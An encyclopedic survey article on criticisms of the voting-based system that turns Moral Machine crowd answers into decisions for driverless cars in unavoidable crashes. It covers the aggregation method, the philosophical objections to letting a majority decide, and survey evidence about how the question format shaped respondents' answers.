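# Criticisms of Voting-Based Machine Ethics and the Aggregation of Crowd Moral Preferences

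## How the voting-based system turns crowd answers into decisions

In voting-based machine ethics, software estimates how a large group of people would judge a moral dilemma and then picks the outcome the group would prefer. The approach borrows from computational social choice, which uses computer science to study voting and other rules for combining preferences. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) applied it to driverless cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Their system chooses between the outcomes of an unavoidable accident by averaging the moral preferences of 1.3 million visitors to a website. They argued that ethicists have disputed the right principles for centuries without producing a specification a programmer could use, and that society's aggregated opinion can stand in for one. Critics have since objected to the artificial dilemmas, the crowd and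 its answers, the arithmetic of averaging, and the idea that a majority can settle what is right.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the MIT Media Lab developed the system together. According to The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon, became interested in the answers the website had gathered and teamed up with Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind it. Noothigattu and colleagues published the work in April 2018 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. Neil Gaikwad, the second of the seven authors and then a graduate student at MIT, says he built the system with his colleagues. He is now an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and the founding director of its Society-Centered AI Lab.

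### The Moral Machine task and its two datasets

The preferences come from Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT launched in June 2016. It shows a driverless car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. Each outcome kills one group of characters and spares another, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The groups contain one to five characters from 20 types, among them pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Each session has 13 dilemmas: two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of characters, plus one that is entirely random (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*). Visitors may play as many sessions as they like.

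Noothigattu and colleagues turned each outcome, which they call an alternative, into a list of 22 features. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians. Another records whether pedestrians are crossing legally or illegally, or whether the scenario doesn't specify. The other 20 count the characters of each type. They then added the total number of characters as a derived 23rd feature.

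Two bodies of data from this site are easily confused. The voting-based system uses 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 voters. The Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018, reports on 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people. Awad and colleagues aimed to measure people's preferences and how they differ between countries, and did not build a system that makes decisions. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan worked on both projects. Gaikwad worked on the voting-based system but is not an author of the *Nature* study.

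### From answers to one set of weights

The method has four steps: collecting comparisons, learning a model of each voter, merging the models into one, and choosing. The website had already collected the comparisons.

In the learning step, the software estimates a preference vector for each voter, written β, with one weight per feature. Multiplying each feature of an alternative x by its weight and adding up the products gives a score, β · x. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model treats this score as the centre of a bell curve. On any given occasion, the voter's liking for x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean β · x and variance ½. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work on comparative judgment in 1927. It follows that the probability of a voter preferring x to z is

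P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, converts a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 84%, and a gap of 2 gives about 98%.

The software then searches for the β that makes the voter's actual answers most probable, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation. If Xⱼ is the alternative that the voter chose in dilemma j and Zⱼ the one they turned down, the quantity to maximise is

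L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ(β · (Xⱼ − Zⱼ)).

This function is concave, so a search cannot get stuck on a false peak, which makes it feasible to fit 1.3 million separate models.

Adding up weights is a strong assumption about moral judgment. It means that a second child in the road counts exactly as much as the first, and that the weight on an elderly man is the same whether he crosses on green or on red. Noothigattu and colleagues present the linear form as a simple choice to illustrate their framework, and note that a richer one would need new methods for learning and merging. Even so, the representation is still in use. In the Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026) taught the same learning step under the name "virtual democracy", and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) models each country as a Moral Machine voter with 24 weights.

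A car in an emergency has a split second to act, too little time to consult 1.3 million models. The authors therefore merged them beforehand by taking the plain average:

β̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ βᵢ.

Averaging the voters' vectors was their second choice. They wanted a summary that reproduces the mean profile, which is the average probability that voters give each possible ranking of the options, with every voter counting equally. They found no straightforward way to compute such a summary, so they matched utilities instead. They proved that the average vector is the one whose utilities are closest to the mean of the voters' utilities by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

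The software can then choose quickly by computing β̄ · x for each alternative and picking the one with the highest score.

### Why the choice needs no ballot, and what that leaves out

The final calculation does not resemble an election, but the authors justify it with a theorem. If preferences follow a single Thurstone-Mosteller model, the alternative with the highest score wins, or at least ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all alternatives alike and never penalises an alternative for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules qualify, including plurality, the Borda count, which gives an alternative more points the higher each voter ranks it, and Copeland's rule, which counts victories in head-to-head contests.

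The proof relies on symmetry. All the bell curves in the model have the same width, so if the curve for *a* is centred higher than the curve for *b*, any ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule that meets the three conditions therefore cannot elect *b* without also electing *a*.

All of this is true of the averaged model, but common voting rules might not agree about the 1.3 million original voters, and they often disagree when the electorate is varied. Even under a single rule, the winner can change when losing options are removed. In an example from "A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making", half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count elects x, but it elects y if u and v are removed. Averaging removes this kind of conflict before any voting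 rule is applied. The paper acknowledges that its theorem would no longer apply if the system kept even a few distinct models instead of one.

An invented example shows how averaging can depart from majority rule. Three voters care about two features, and their preference vectors are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 4), which average to (2/3, 4/3). The choice is between alternative A, with features (1, 0), and alternative B, with features (0, 1).

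| | Score of A | Score of B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 4 | B |
| Averaged model | 2/3 | 4/3 | B |

Two voters out of three prefer A, but the averaged model picks B. A would still win an equal vote if the scores were read as probabilities. By the formula above, each of the first two voters favours A with a probability of about 84% and the third almost never does, so A would get about 56% of the vote. The model picks B because Voter 3's vector is four times as long. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a long vector means that a person's answers follow a firm pattern, and a short one means that they look closer to random. Averaging therefore gives more weight to voters with firmer patterns, whereas a majority vote weights everyone equally.

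Procaccia's public description left out this difference. He told Axios in *Researchers go after the biggest problem with self-driving cars* (2017) that when the system encounters a dilemma, "it essentially holds an election" among the 1.3 million voters. The implemented version uses one averaged vector and doesn't work out how any individual would vote. How much that matters in practice depends on how often this shortcut would produce a different result from counting individual votes.

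### What the tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on 20 artificial voters, whose true preference vectors over 10 features they knew because they had generated them. They estimated each voter's vector from that voter's answers to a set of comparisons. They then ran a Borda count over five alternatives with the true vectors and again with the estimates, and checked whether the winner was the same. The winners matched in 84.3% of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% with 100.

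These figures depend considerably on the set-up. Doubling the number of voters to 40 raised the result at 30 comparisons to 89.3%, while doubling the number of features to 20 lowered it to 74.6%. The Moral Machine data have 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per voter, both of which make the task harder. But they also have far more voters, and random errors in a million estimates should partly cancel. The artificial results therefore don't establish the real system's accuracy, which could be higher or lower.

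The real data allowed a test of only the averaging. The test took the 1.3 million learned vectors as given and compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner of a fuller vote, which was approximated by repeatedly drawing a voter at random and then a ranking from that voter's model. Across 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2% of the time with two alternatives and 95.1% of the time with ten. Reversals like the one in the invented example are therefore possible but seem to be rare in two-way choices.

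That is decent evidence that averaging loses little overall, but not that the learned vectors match the voters' actual preferences, since both sides of the comparison use the same vectors. MIT Media Lab's project page, *A voting-based system for ethical decision making*, nevertheless claims that the system's decision would probably match the result of asking all 1.3 million voters. The paper is more careful and says it is not known which alternative the actual voters would select. The percentages also do not measure moral correctness. If the fuller vote favoured a terrible outcome and the averaged model picked the same one, the test would count this as a success.

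### Limits that the authors concede

Procaccia told Axios that the system was a proof of concept and not "ready for deployment", and the paper also lists weaknesses. One is that visitors to the website may know little about the dilemmas or click through them without much thought. Procaccia and his coauthors believe that combining the votes cancels out much of this noise. That is plausible for random slips, but averaging will not remove a mistake that most voters share. The researchers also point to a later project on distributing donated food, whose voters had a direct stake in the decisions and gave more careful answers.

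Another problem is that each person gives few answers. With 14 comparisons and 23 weights, many different vectors can fit one voter equally well. If a vector reproduces all of a voter's answers, making it longer always raises the likelihood, so the length of the estimate may reflect where the software stops searching rather than how firmly the person holds the view. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a remedy by Richard Kim and others, who assumed that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's model can draw on everyone's data. This improved predictions of people's choices on the Moral Machine data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead excludes people with few answers, using only Moral Machine participants who gave between 100 and 500 responses.

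The paper also raises the question of whether features such as gender and profession should help determine who lives. The system does use such features. When The Outline put sample cases to Procaccia, he said it would kill a criminal to spare someone who is not a criminal, and a homeless person to spare someone who is not homeless. Ethical guidelines issued by a German government commission in 2017 reject distinctions by personal features and would rule out a system of this kind. The features are also too coarse, since they leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. Every character on the website either certainly dies or certainly survives. Awad and colleagues call that assumption technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep their project tractable.

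Finally, Noothigattu and colleagues say the system should be a last resort, used only after every technical means of avoiding the dilemma has failed and when the law doesn't determine what to do. They hope to add ethical and legal principles over time, with the crowd's preference as the fallback wherever those principles don't determine a choice. So far the restriction is only an instruction for use, because the implemented algorithm accepts any finite set of alternatives and returns a winner. Another part of the car would have to establish that no better options remained.

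## Philosophical arguments: artificial dilemmas and the authority of a majority

Philosophers have raised two separate objections to the voting-based system. The first is that the dilemmas on Moral Machine are so unlike driving that the answers cannot guide a car. The second, which would apply even if the questions were perfect, is that a majority's preference for an act does not make the act right.

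### Certain outcomes and real driving

Every Moral Machine dilemma offers two options, states exactly who will die under each, and asks for a single decision. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that driving is nothing like this. She expects driverless cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process. The sensors give an incomplete picture of the road, so the software assigns probabilities to the states the road might be in. It picks an action, takes in new readings, revises the probabilities and picks again. A policy specifies which action to take for each set of probabilities, and the best policy has the highest expected reward over the whole sequence, with later rewards counting for less. If so, a car has made a long series of choices about speed and distance before any collision becomes unavoidable, and those choices strongly affect whether anyone is in danger.

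Roff also quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who points out that nobody in a trolley case asks what would happen if the same principle governed a large number of cases, which is a serious omission for a fleet of cars. According to *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), the trolley frame reduces the ethics of driverless cars to what one driver ought to do, and then makes the answer a rule for every vehicle. A driver who swerves towards a homeless man makes one terrible choice, but a rule that makes every car do so is a social policy that puts all homeless people at greater risk whenever they cross a road.

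The voting data also include no choices between uncertain outcomes. The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?*, published the same day as the *Nature* study, gives the example of a 10% probability of killing a child against a 50% probability of killing a pensioner. If we multiply each probability by the badness of the death, the car should protect the child only if the child's death is more than five times as bad. We therefore need to know how much worse people consider the child's death, not just that most would rather save the child. An engineer could multiply the voting-based system's numerical weights by probabilities, but the software infers those weights from choices between deaths that were certain to happen, so nobody knows whether they would predict what voters think about risks.

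In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, Basl and Behrends reply that researchers can write the missing details into the dilemmas. A switch might have only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, or the person who pulls it might face a known legal penalty. Moral Machine's creators could add such variables and collect new answers. This seems right, but adding variables would be difficult because the system already has few answers from each voter.

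The two philosophers are still pessimistic about trolley cases, for a reason that better dilemmas would not remove. Driverless cars depend on machine learning, in which programmers supply training examples instead of writing out each step. Two programmers might both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about how to train the car. One wants to devote half the training data to unavoidable accidents. Her colleague objects that such accidents are rare, and that training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more deaths. If the colleague is right, they should leave these accidents out of the training, even if the car then steers into the larger group in some rare emergency. The programmers would be following the principle of saving the most lives, even though the car would do the opposite of what that principle seems to require in the dilemma.

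Noothigattu and colleagues could answer that their algorithm is a separate component, so nobody has to train the driving software on accidents. But the component still needs data on who is in the road. Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote his article in *Enter Technico* as a doctoral candidate, notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Engineers who wanted to use the crowd's weights would first have to train the car's software to distinguish a doctor from a homeless person, and they would have to justify working on that instead of on detecting pedestrians of any kind.

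### Dilemmas as a yardstick

LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that even a realistic dilemma is the wrong tool for checking a machine's ethics. Philosophers use thought experiments to isolate intuitions, changing one detail of a case to see whether people's judgments change. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it, although both acts kill one person and save five. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley in a 1967 discussion of abortion, where it was useful because readers have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys than about abortion. According to LaCroix, such an exercise leads to a conditional conclusion that if people have roughly these intuitions, a particular principle explains why. It doesn't establish which act is right, and dilemmas are designed to have no clear solution.

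A machine learning benchmark needs correct answers. It consists of a dataset and a metric that scores performance on it. If the dataset is a collection of Moral Machine answers, a high score means that a system agrees with average opinion, and calling this ethical performance substitutes survey data for moral facts. LaCroix considers the reply that there are no moral facts, so public acceptability is the closest thing available. He grants the point, but thinks that researchers too often present a sociological measurement as an ethical one.

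The charge only partly fits the voting-based system. Noothigattu and colleagues tested their averaging against a fuller vote rather than a moral standard. LaCroix also dates their paper a month after the *Nature* study, which makes it look as if a descriptive survey later turned into a recommendation, but they released it in 2017, the year before the study.

His argument applies more directly to research on language models. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), Ahmad and Takemoto compared the choices of 52 models with the human answers. Such a comparison can show whose judgments a model resembles, but not whether those judgments are morally right. The human answers favour executives over homeless people, so a model that ignored social status would match them less closely. The results may not even reflect a stable tendency in the model. In *Robustness of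 large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that even relabelling the two options could change the answers.

### From a preference to a permission

Suppose that researchers ran a better survey, with realistic risks and careful wording. Someone would still have to get from the result to an instruction for the car. The reasoning would go roughly as follows:

1. Most visitors choose outcome X.
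2. So the public believes that X is morally better.
3. If the public believes that X is better, it is permissible to bring X about.
4. So engineers may program cars to bring X about.

The philosopher John Harris attacks this kind of reasoning in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). He accuses Awad and colleagues of taking the third step, presuming that citizens' agreement gives "moral license" to spare some people and condemn others. He thinks a solution to a dilemma has to show how someone weighed the circumstances and found persuasive reasons for one outcome, which a count of clicks can't show. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane quote this requirement with approval in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021). Harris's accusation is a little unfair, since Awad and colleagues offered the preferences as building blocks for discussion and allowed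 that policymakers might not endorse them. Noothigattu and colleagues come closer to this inference, because their software does turn people's answers into a choice, though only as a last resort.

The Conversation article questions the move from the first step to the second. It argues that clicks on an online quiz show what people think before they use their judgment, whereas working out the right thing to do takes serious thought. Hubert Etienne, another philosopher, objects to adding such answers together. Rigley (2022), summarizing Etienne's paper in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, quotes his claim that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge".

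Etienne also argues that a car is not a moral agent, so the chain of responsibility breaks when it makes an ethical decision. That objection, if sound, applies to all crash software, including software whose rules come from Kant. It is also doubtful that the chain breaks. Patrick Lin, whom Roff cites, holds that designers bear more responsibility for bad outcomes because, unlike a panicking driver, they have time to get it right. A vote does give the manufacturer an excuse, since it could say that the public chose the outcome, even though none of the 1.3 million visitors agreed to take responsibility for it.

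The remaining complaint concerns democracy. The Conversation article asks us to imagine a human driver who justified her actions in an accident by saying they matched other people's views. Citizens in a democracy owe each other reasons, and a survey of this kind does not record the reasons for people's preferences. Etienne goes further. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the University of Oxford's abstract of a talk he gave, describes theories of computational social choice as a great danger for democracies. That seems overstated, since elections add up preferences too. But voters hear the case against their own side before an election and can vote the winner out afterwards, while visitors to Moral Machine had neither opportunity.

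### Who sets up the vote

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot avoid imposing their own ethics on everyone else by turning to a crowd. Society has no single aggregate view for a machine to find, so someone has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Different decisions give different results.

Driverless cars would have to choose on every trip between travelling faster and using less energy. If the software learns from its passengers, it will tend to favour speed, although everyone else has to live with the pollution. Children under 15, who make up about a quarter of humanity, rarely get a vote, and future generations cannot vote at all. Preferences are also hard to measure. An environmentalist who drives fast shows one preference in her driving and another on a questionnaire, and either could be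 taken as her true view. In 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, the annual rates ranged from −6%, at which later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains are worthless. Baum attributes much of this spread to differences in how the researchers measured the rates.

Combining people's answers by majority can fail to produce a winner even when everyone's view is clear. If three people rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone then has to choose a rule for breaking the cycle.

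No vote can settle from the start whose views count, how to measure them, or how to combine them, because a vote on who may vote already needs an electorate. Women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. In the voting-based system, Noothigattu and colleagues, not the crowd, made these ethical decisions when they counted whoever came to the website, measured moral views by clicks, and combined them by averaging.

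The argument removes one attraction of voting, its apparent neutrality, but it does not show that designers should ignore the public. As Baum points out, a programmer who builds in a fixed theory must also decide whether animals or future people count.

### Whether individual mistakes cancel out

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggest that aggregating many people's moral views may produce a system that is morally better than any individual human, for example because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" average out. If so, Etienne would be wrong to assume that a sum of poor judgments must be poor.

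The Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, shows when this can work. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that 101 people vote on it independently, and that each is right with probability p. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, which has the probability

P = Σₖ C(101, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

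A bigger crowd makes both effects stronger. With 1.3 million independent voters, the majority would be right about 99% of the time if each voter had a 50.1% chance of being right, and about 1% of the time if each had a 49.9% chance. So the size of the Moral Machine crowd does not by itself show that its majority is right. If prejudice makes people slightly more likely to be wrong than right on a question, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

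The majority's reliability also depends on voters making their mistakes independently. If some common influence, such as a misleading picture, caused every voter to judge wrongly in one dilemma out of five, the majority would be right at most 80% of the time, however many people voted. Conitzer and colleagues refer specifically to idiosyncratic mistakes, and their point holds for those.

The defence also assumes that there is a right answer for the crowd to approach, but Noothigattu and colleagues turned to voting because they had no agreed principle that could supply one. Baum likewise argues, about any appeal to a wise crowd, that "better results" must mean better by some standard, and that using the crowd's own opinion as the standard would be circular. Anyone who already had an independent standard could consider programming it directly.

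### Reasons to consult the public anyway

Other defences of voting don't assume that there is a right answer. People will continue to disagree about trolley cases. Utilitarians would divert the trolley to save five people, some deontologists think this is wrong, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin so that all six people have the same chance of survival. A company that picks one of these theories imposes it on everyone who rejects it. Savulescu and colleagues warn that ignoring the public risks a "tyranny of the unusual few", since moral philosophers also rely on intuitions, and theirs may be idiosyncratic. A procedure that gives everyone a say has a claim to fairness even if it sometimes gives a bad answer. This is a good reason to hold some kind of vote, but a weaker defence of this particular vote, because the people at risk on the road had no assurance of being among the voters.

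Proponents can also argue that public acceptance matters because driverless cars will save no lives if people refuse to buy them or allow them on the road. But people may not want to buy the kind of car they approve of. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in which 76% of participants said they would prefer cars to save the most lives. On a scale up to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice them. They were also less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required it to save the most lives. A company that followed the majority's moral preference could therefore sell fewer cars.

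Savulescu and colleagues propose a middle course called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Policymakers begin with data on public preferences and screen out answers that depend on wording, passing moods or an unrepresentative sample. They also check, where they can, whether people act as they say they would. Then they compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. They give a preference more weight when more theories support it, and discard one that all reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. The philosophers apply the method to three preferences from the Moral Machine experiment and one, about disability, from a separate study of decisions about infants in intensive care.

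| Public preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Reject, on a strict reading | Accept | Accept | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Reject | Accept | Accept for large age gaps | Needs more deliberation; perhaps large gaps only |
| Save women over men | Reject | Reject | Reject | Drop |
| Save people without a disability | Reject | Depends on its effect on well-being | Perhaps, if very severe | Unresolved |

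Savulescu and colleagues' proposal answers the objection about majorities by treating public opinion as one reason among several, not as decisive, so a prejudice can be rejected if ethical theories don't support it. The outcome then depends largely on theory. Theory alone would rule out the preference for saving women, and the survey doesn't settle the questions of age and disability. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling preferences that some theories support and others reject. They suggest that policymakers could give more weight to theories that better reflect public views, which would let majority opinion influence the outcome where philosophers disagree. Baum's question also applies to the theories, because someone has to choose them.

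### The public's decision and the engineer's objection

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair build on this proposal in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which Hölzer reviews. They argue that the public cannot avoid deciding whom cars should save, and that neither academic theory nor majority opinion is enough alone. When theory and opinion give no clear answer, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker. For instance, surveys conflict on whether age should matter, and so do theories, but the right to non-discrimination favours ignoring it. Hölzer likes the idea but doubts that it adds much, because the theories that forbid discrimination already support the same conclusion, and a tie-breaker can exclude some policies without selecting one of the rest.

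Hölzer also questions one of the book's main pieces of evidence. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of people in a survey by Bigman and Gray still wanted to save the greater number when they could choose equal treatment instead, which 17.9% did. Hölzer reads the survey's supplementary data as showing the reverse. If he is right, the book loses much of its support for calling the preference for saving the greater number dominant.

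Hölzer's main criticism is technical. Paulo and Kirchmair defend trolley cases by setting probabilities aside as irrelevant to the moral issue, but later tell regulators that probabilities matter. Hölzer thinks regulators should start from the probabilities. A car that swerves may lose control, roll over or hit someone its sensors missed. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already allows evasive action only if it is at least as safe as braking, causes no collision with another road user, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. He concludes that cars should brake by default until they can predict well enough what would happen if they swerved.

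Moral Machine rules this answer out by stipulating that the brakes have failed. Braking in lane is also not morally neutral, because it leaves the people in front of the car in danger, even if there are five of them and only one person on the pavement. But Hölzer's rule makes it much harder to say when a car should use the crowd's preferences. The car would have to determine that braking could not prevent the deaths and, with some confidence, who would die if it swerved.

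## What surveys and experiments show about the crowd's answers

Even someone who accepts public opinion as a guide for programming cars could doubt that Moral Machine measured it. Visitors to the website selected themselves, and they had no way to say that a difference between victims should not count. Several research teams have tested how much these problems affect the answers.

### Who took part

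Most of what researchers know about visitors to the Moral Machine site comes from an optional survey they added in October 2016. Of the 2.3 million people in the experiment, 492,921 filled it in. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s, as Awad and colleagues report in the supplement to their study. Participation in the experiment also varied widely by country, ranging from 101 to 448,125 respondents among the 130 countries with at least 100.

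Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was self-selected and warn policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". They argue that the sample still resembles the internet-connected, technically minded people who are likely to buy driverless cars first. But a rule about collisions also affects pedestrians who will never own such a car. Elderly and homeless people appear on the site as possible victims, but probably few of them voted. In a letter to *Nature* in 2019, Barry Dewitt, Baruch Fischhoff and Nils-Eric Sahlin objected that the experiment is no basis for policymaking.

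The researchers checked whether the skewed sample had skewed the results. They compared respondents by gender, age, income, education, politics and religion. None of the nine preferences they measured reversed between groups. Both men and women favoured sparing women, for example, though women did so more strongly. If every group leans the same way, changing the groups' sizes cannot reverse the overall result. For the United States, the researchers also sorted respondents into 280 combinations of age, gender, income and education, and reweighted them to match census data. Only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much.

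Reweighting assumes that, for example, young women who took the test judge as other young women would. Someone who found it repugnant to choose between a doctor and a homeless person may have closed the page, and adjusting for age or income cannot recover that person's answer. There is also no neutral way to weight countries. Equal weights would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weights based on population would give China and India a large share of the total.

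Noothigattu and colleagues weighted all voters equally and made no such correction, so groups with more visitors to the site have more influence. The checks by Awad and colleagues suggest that this rarely reverses a preference, but the voting-based system's choices also depend on how strong each preference is. For example, the preference for sparing the young is much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The number of adults the system would sacrifice to save one child therefore depends partly on which countries the site's visitors came from.

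### Adding a third option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) examined the question people were asked rather than who answered it. They recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom to match each population by age, gender and ethnicity, although older people were slightly underrepresented. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons.

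In one study, each participant was randomly assigned one of two versions of a survey. One version asked, for example, whether cars should be programmed to kill men and save women or to kill women and save men. The other added a third option, to treat the lives of men and women equally. In the first version, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

The third option changed other answers too, according to figures from the survey's supplementary tables given in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024). When participants had to choose between children and elderly people, 96.1% saved the children, but only 22.2% did so when they could choose equal treatment. Support for saving the greater number fell from 99.6% to 60.0%.

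Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held different views to begin with, so the extra option almost certainly caused the gap. The forced-choice group also closely reproduced Moral Machine's global pattern, even though its members were far more representative of the general population than the website's visitors. This suggests that in these two countries the format of the question mattered more than Moral Machine's unrepresentative sample. The study can't show whether the same is true elsewhere, and Bigman and Gray accept that preferences may vary between cultures.

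One worry was that people liked the third option only because it didn't mention killing. In a second study, of 843 Americans from an online panel, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law, which Bigman and Gray call the only substantial departure from their first study. Hölzer reads the second study as showing that most people wanted cars to ignore the number of victims. This is hard to accept, because 60% had chosen to save the greater number in the first study, so such a result would have been another substantial departure.

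In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die or whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. They again had only two options, so the appeal of a third cannot explain the result. People seem to answer differently when they choose a policy for a car than when they choose the victims of a single accident.

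### The reply from the Moral Machine team

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the wording of the first study favoured equality. The first two options named a group to kill, but the third, which treated the groups equally, didn't use the word "kill". They argued that it could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In the second study, new wording lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. But most people still chose equality on gender, fitness, status and age, so the wording can explain only part of the effect.

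Awad and colleagues also had their own unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each preference. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors who thought age should not matter could put it in the middle. The team analysed the answers of the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider.

Four strong preferences from the dilemmas also appeared in the slider answers: sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who cross legally over those who don't. Visitors had also favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but on the slider they most often valued high- and low-status characters equally. The middle was the most common slider position for the four preferences that had been weak in the dilemmas: those for women, for fit people, for pedestrians over passengers, and for staying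 on course.

However, the website set each slider's starting position according to the visitor's earlier answers rather than in the middle, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at visitors who had moved the slider in question, but reluctance might still have limited how far these visitors moved it. Because such reluctance would keep people from moving towards the middle, it weakens the evidence that they want to favour the young and makes the move towards equality on status more convincing.

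On gender, fitness and status, both teams found that the most common explicit answer was equality. Their main remaining disagreement is about age.

Awad and colleagues add that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when answering, and decided each dilemma on its other features. If millions had done so, age would have come last among the nine preferences. This is a fair defence of a survey that measures the strength of preferences, but not of the voting-based system, which picks the outcome with the higher score however small the difference. Suppose that 90% of voters ignored gender because they wanted it to play no part, and 10% favoured women. The average would lean slightly towards women, so the car would spare a woman over a man whenever the two outcomes were otherwise alike.

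### Discrimination and Rule 9

Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine website made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal racial bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race. They think the same applies to age, gender and status.

The slider result on social status comes close to a real example. Awad and colleagues say that the choices in the dilemmas may show an implicit bias against lower-status victims, and that people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. The voting-based system learned only from choices in dilemmas, so it would act on any such bias, as Procaccia confirmed when asked about homeless victims.

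The evidence on status supports the criticism that such a system discriminates in a way the majority rejects when asked directly. This is more damaging than the usual criticism, that the system discriminates because the majority wants it to. A defender could answer that people's choices in the dilemmas show what they really prefer, while their slider answers show only what they like to say about themselves. Even if that is true, the engineers are trying to write a rule, and a person can have a bias and sincerely want a rule that forbids acting on it.

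Rule 9 of the 2017 German guidelines bars distinctions by age and other personal features, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues warned in 2018 that governments that refuse to favour children will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car kills children. Bigman and Gray's results make that backlash less certain. On gender and status, people's explicit answers agree with Rule 9, so a government that followed it would not be overruling the public on those two points.

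### Impartiality needs a second rule

A car told to ignore gender still needs a rule for deciding whom to hit, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the two options. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that earlier surveys confused impartiality with the decision rule by offering "equal" treatment without saying what the car would do. They take their definition of impartiality from the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom it means only that certain considerations have no influence on a choice.

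These rules can lead to very different results. Suppose a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and could swerve left and kill only the child or right and kill only the mother. If it stays on course, both die. A random choice among all three options could also kill both. One proposal is to combine rules, so that the car first excludes the outcome with two deaths and then chooses at random between the other two.

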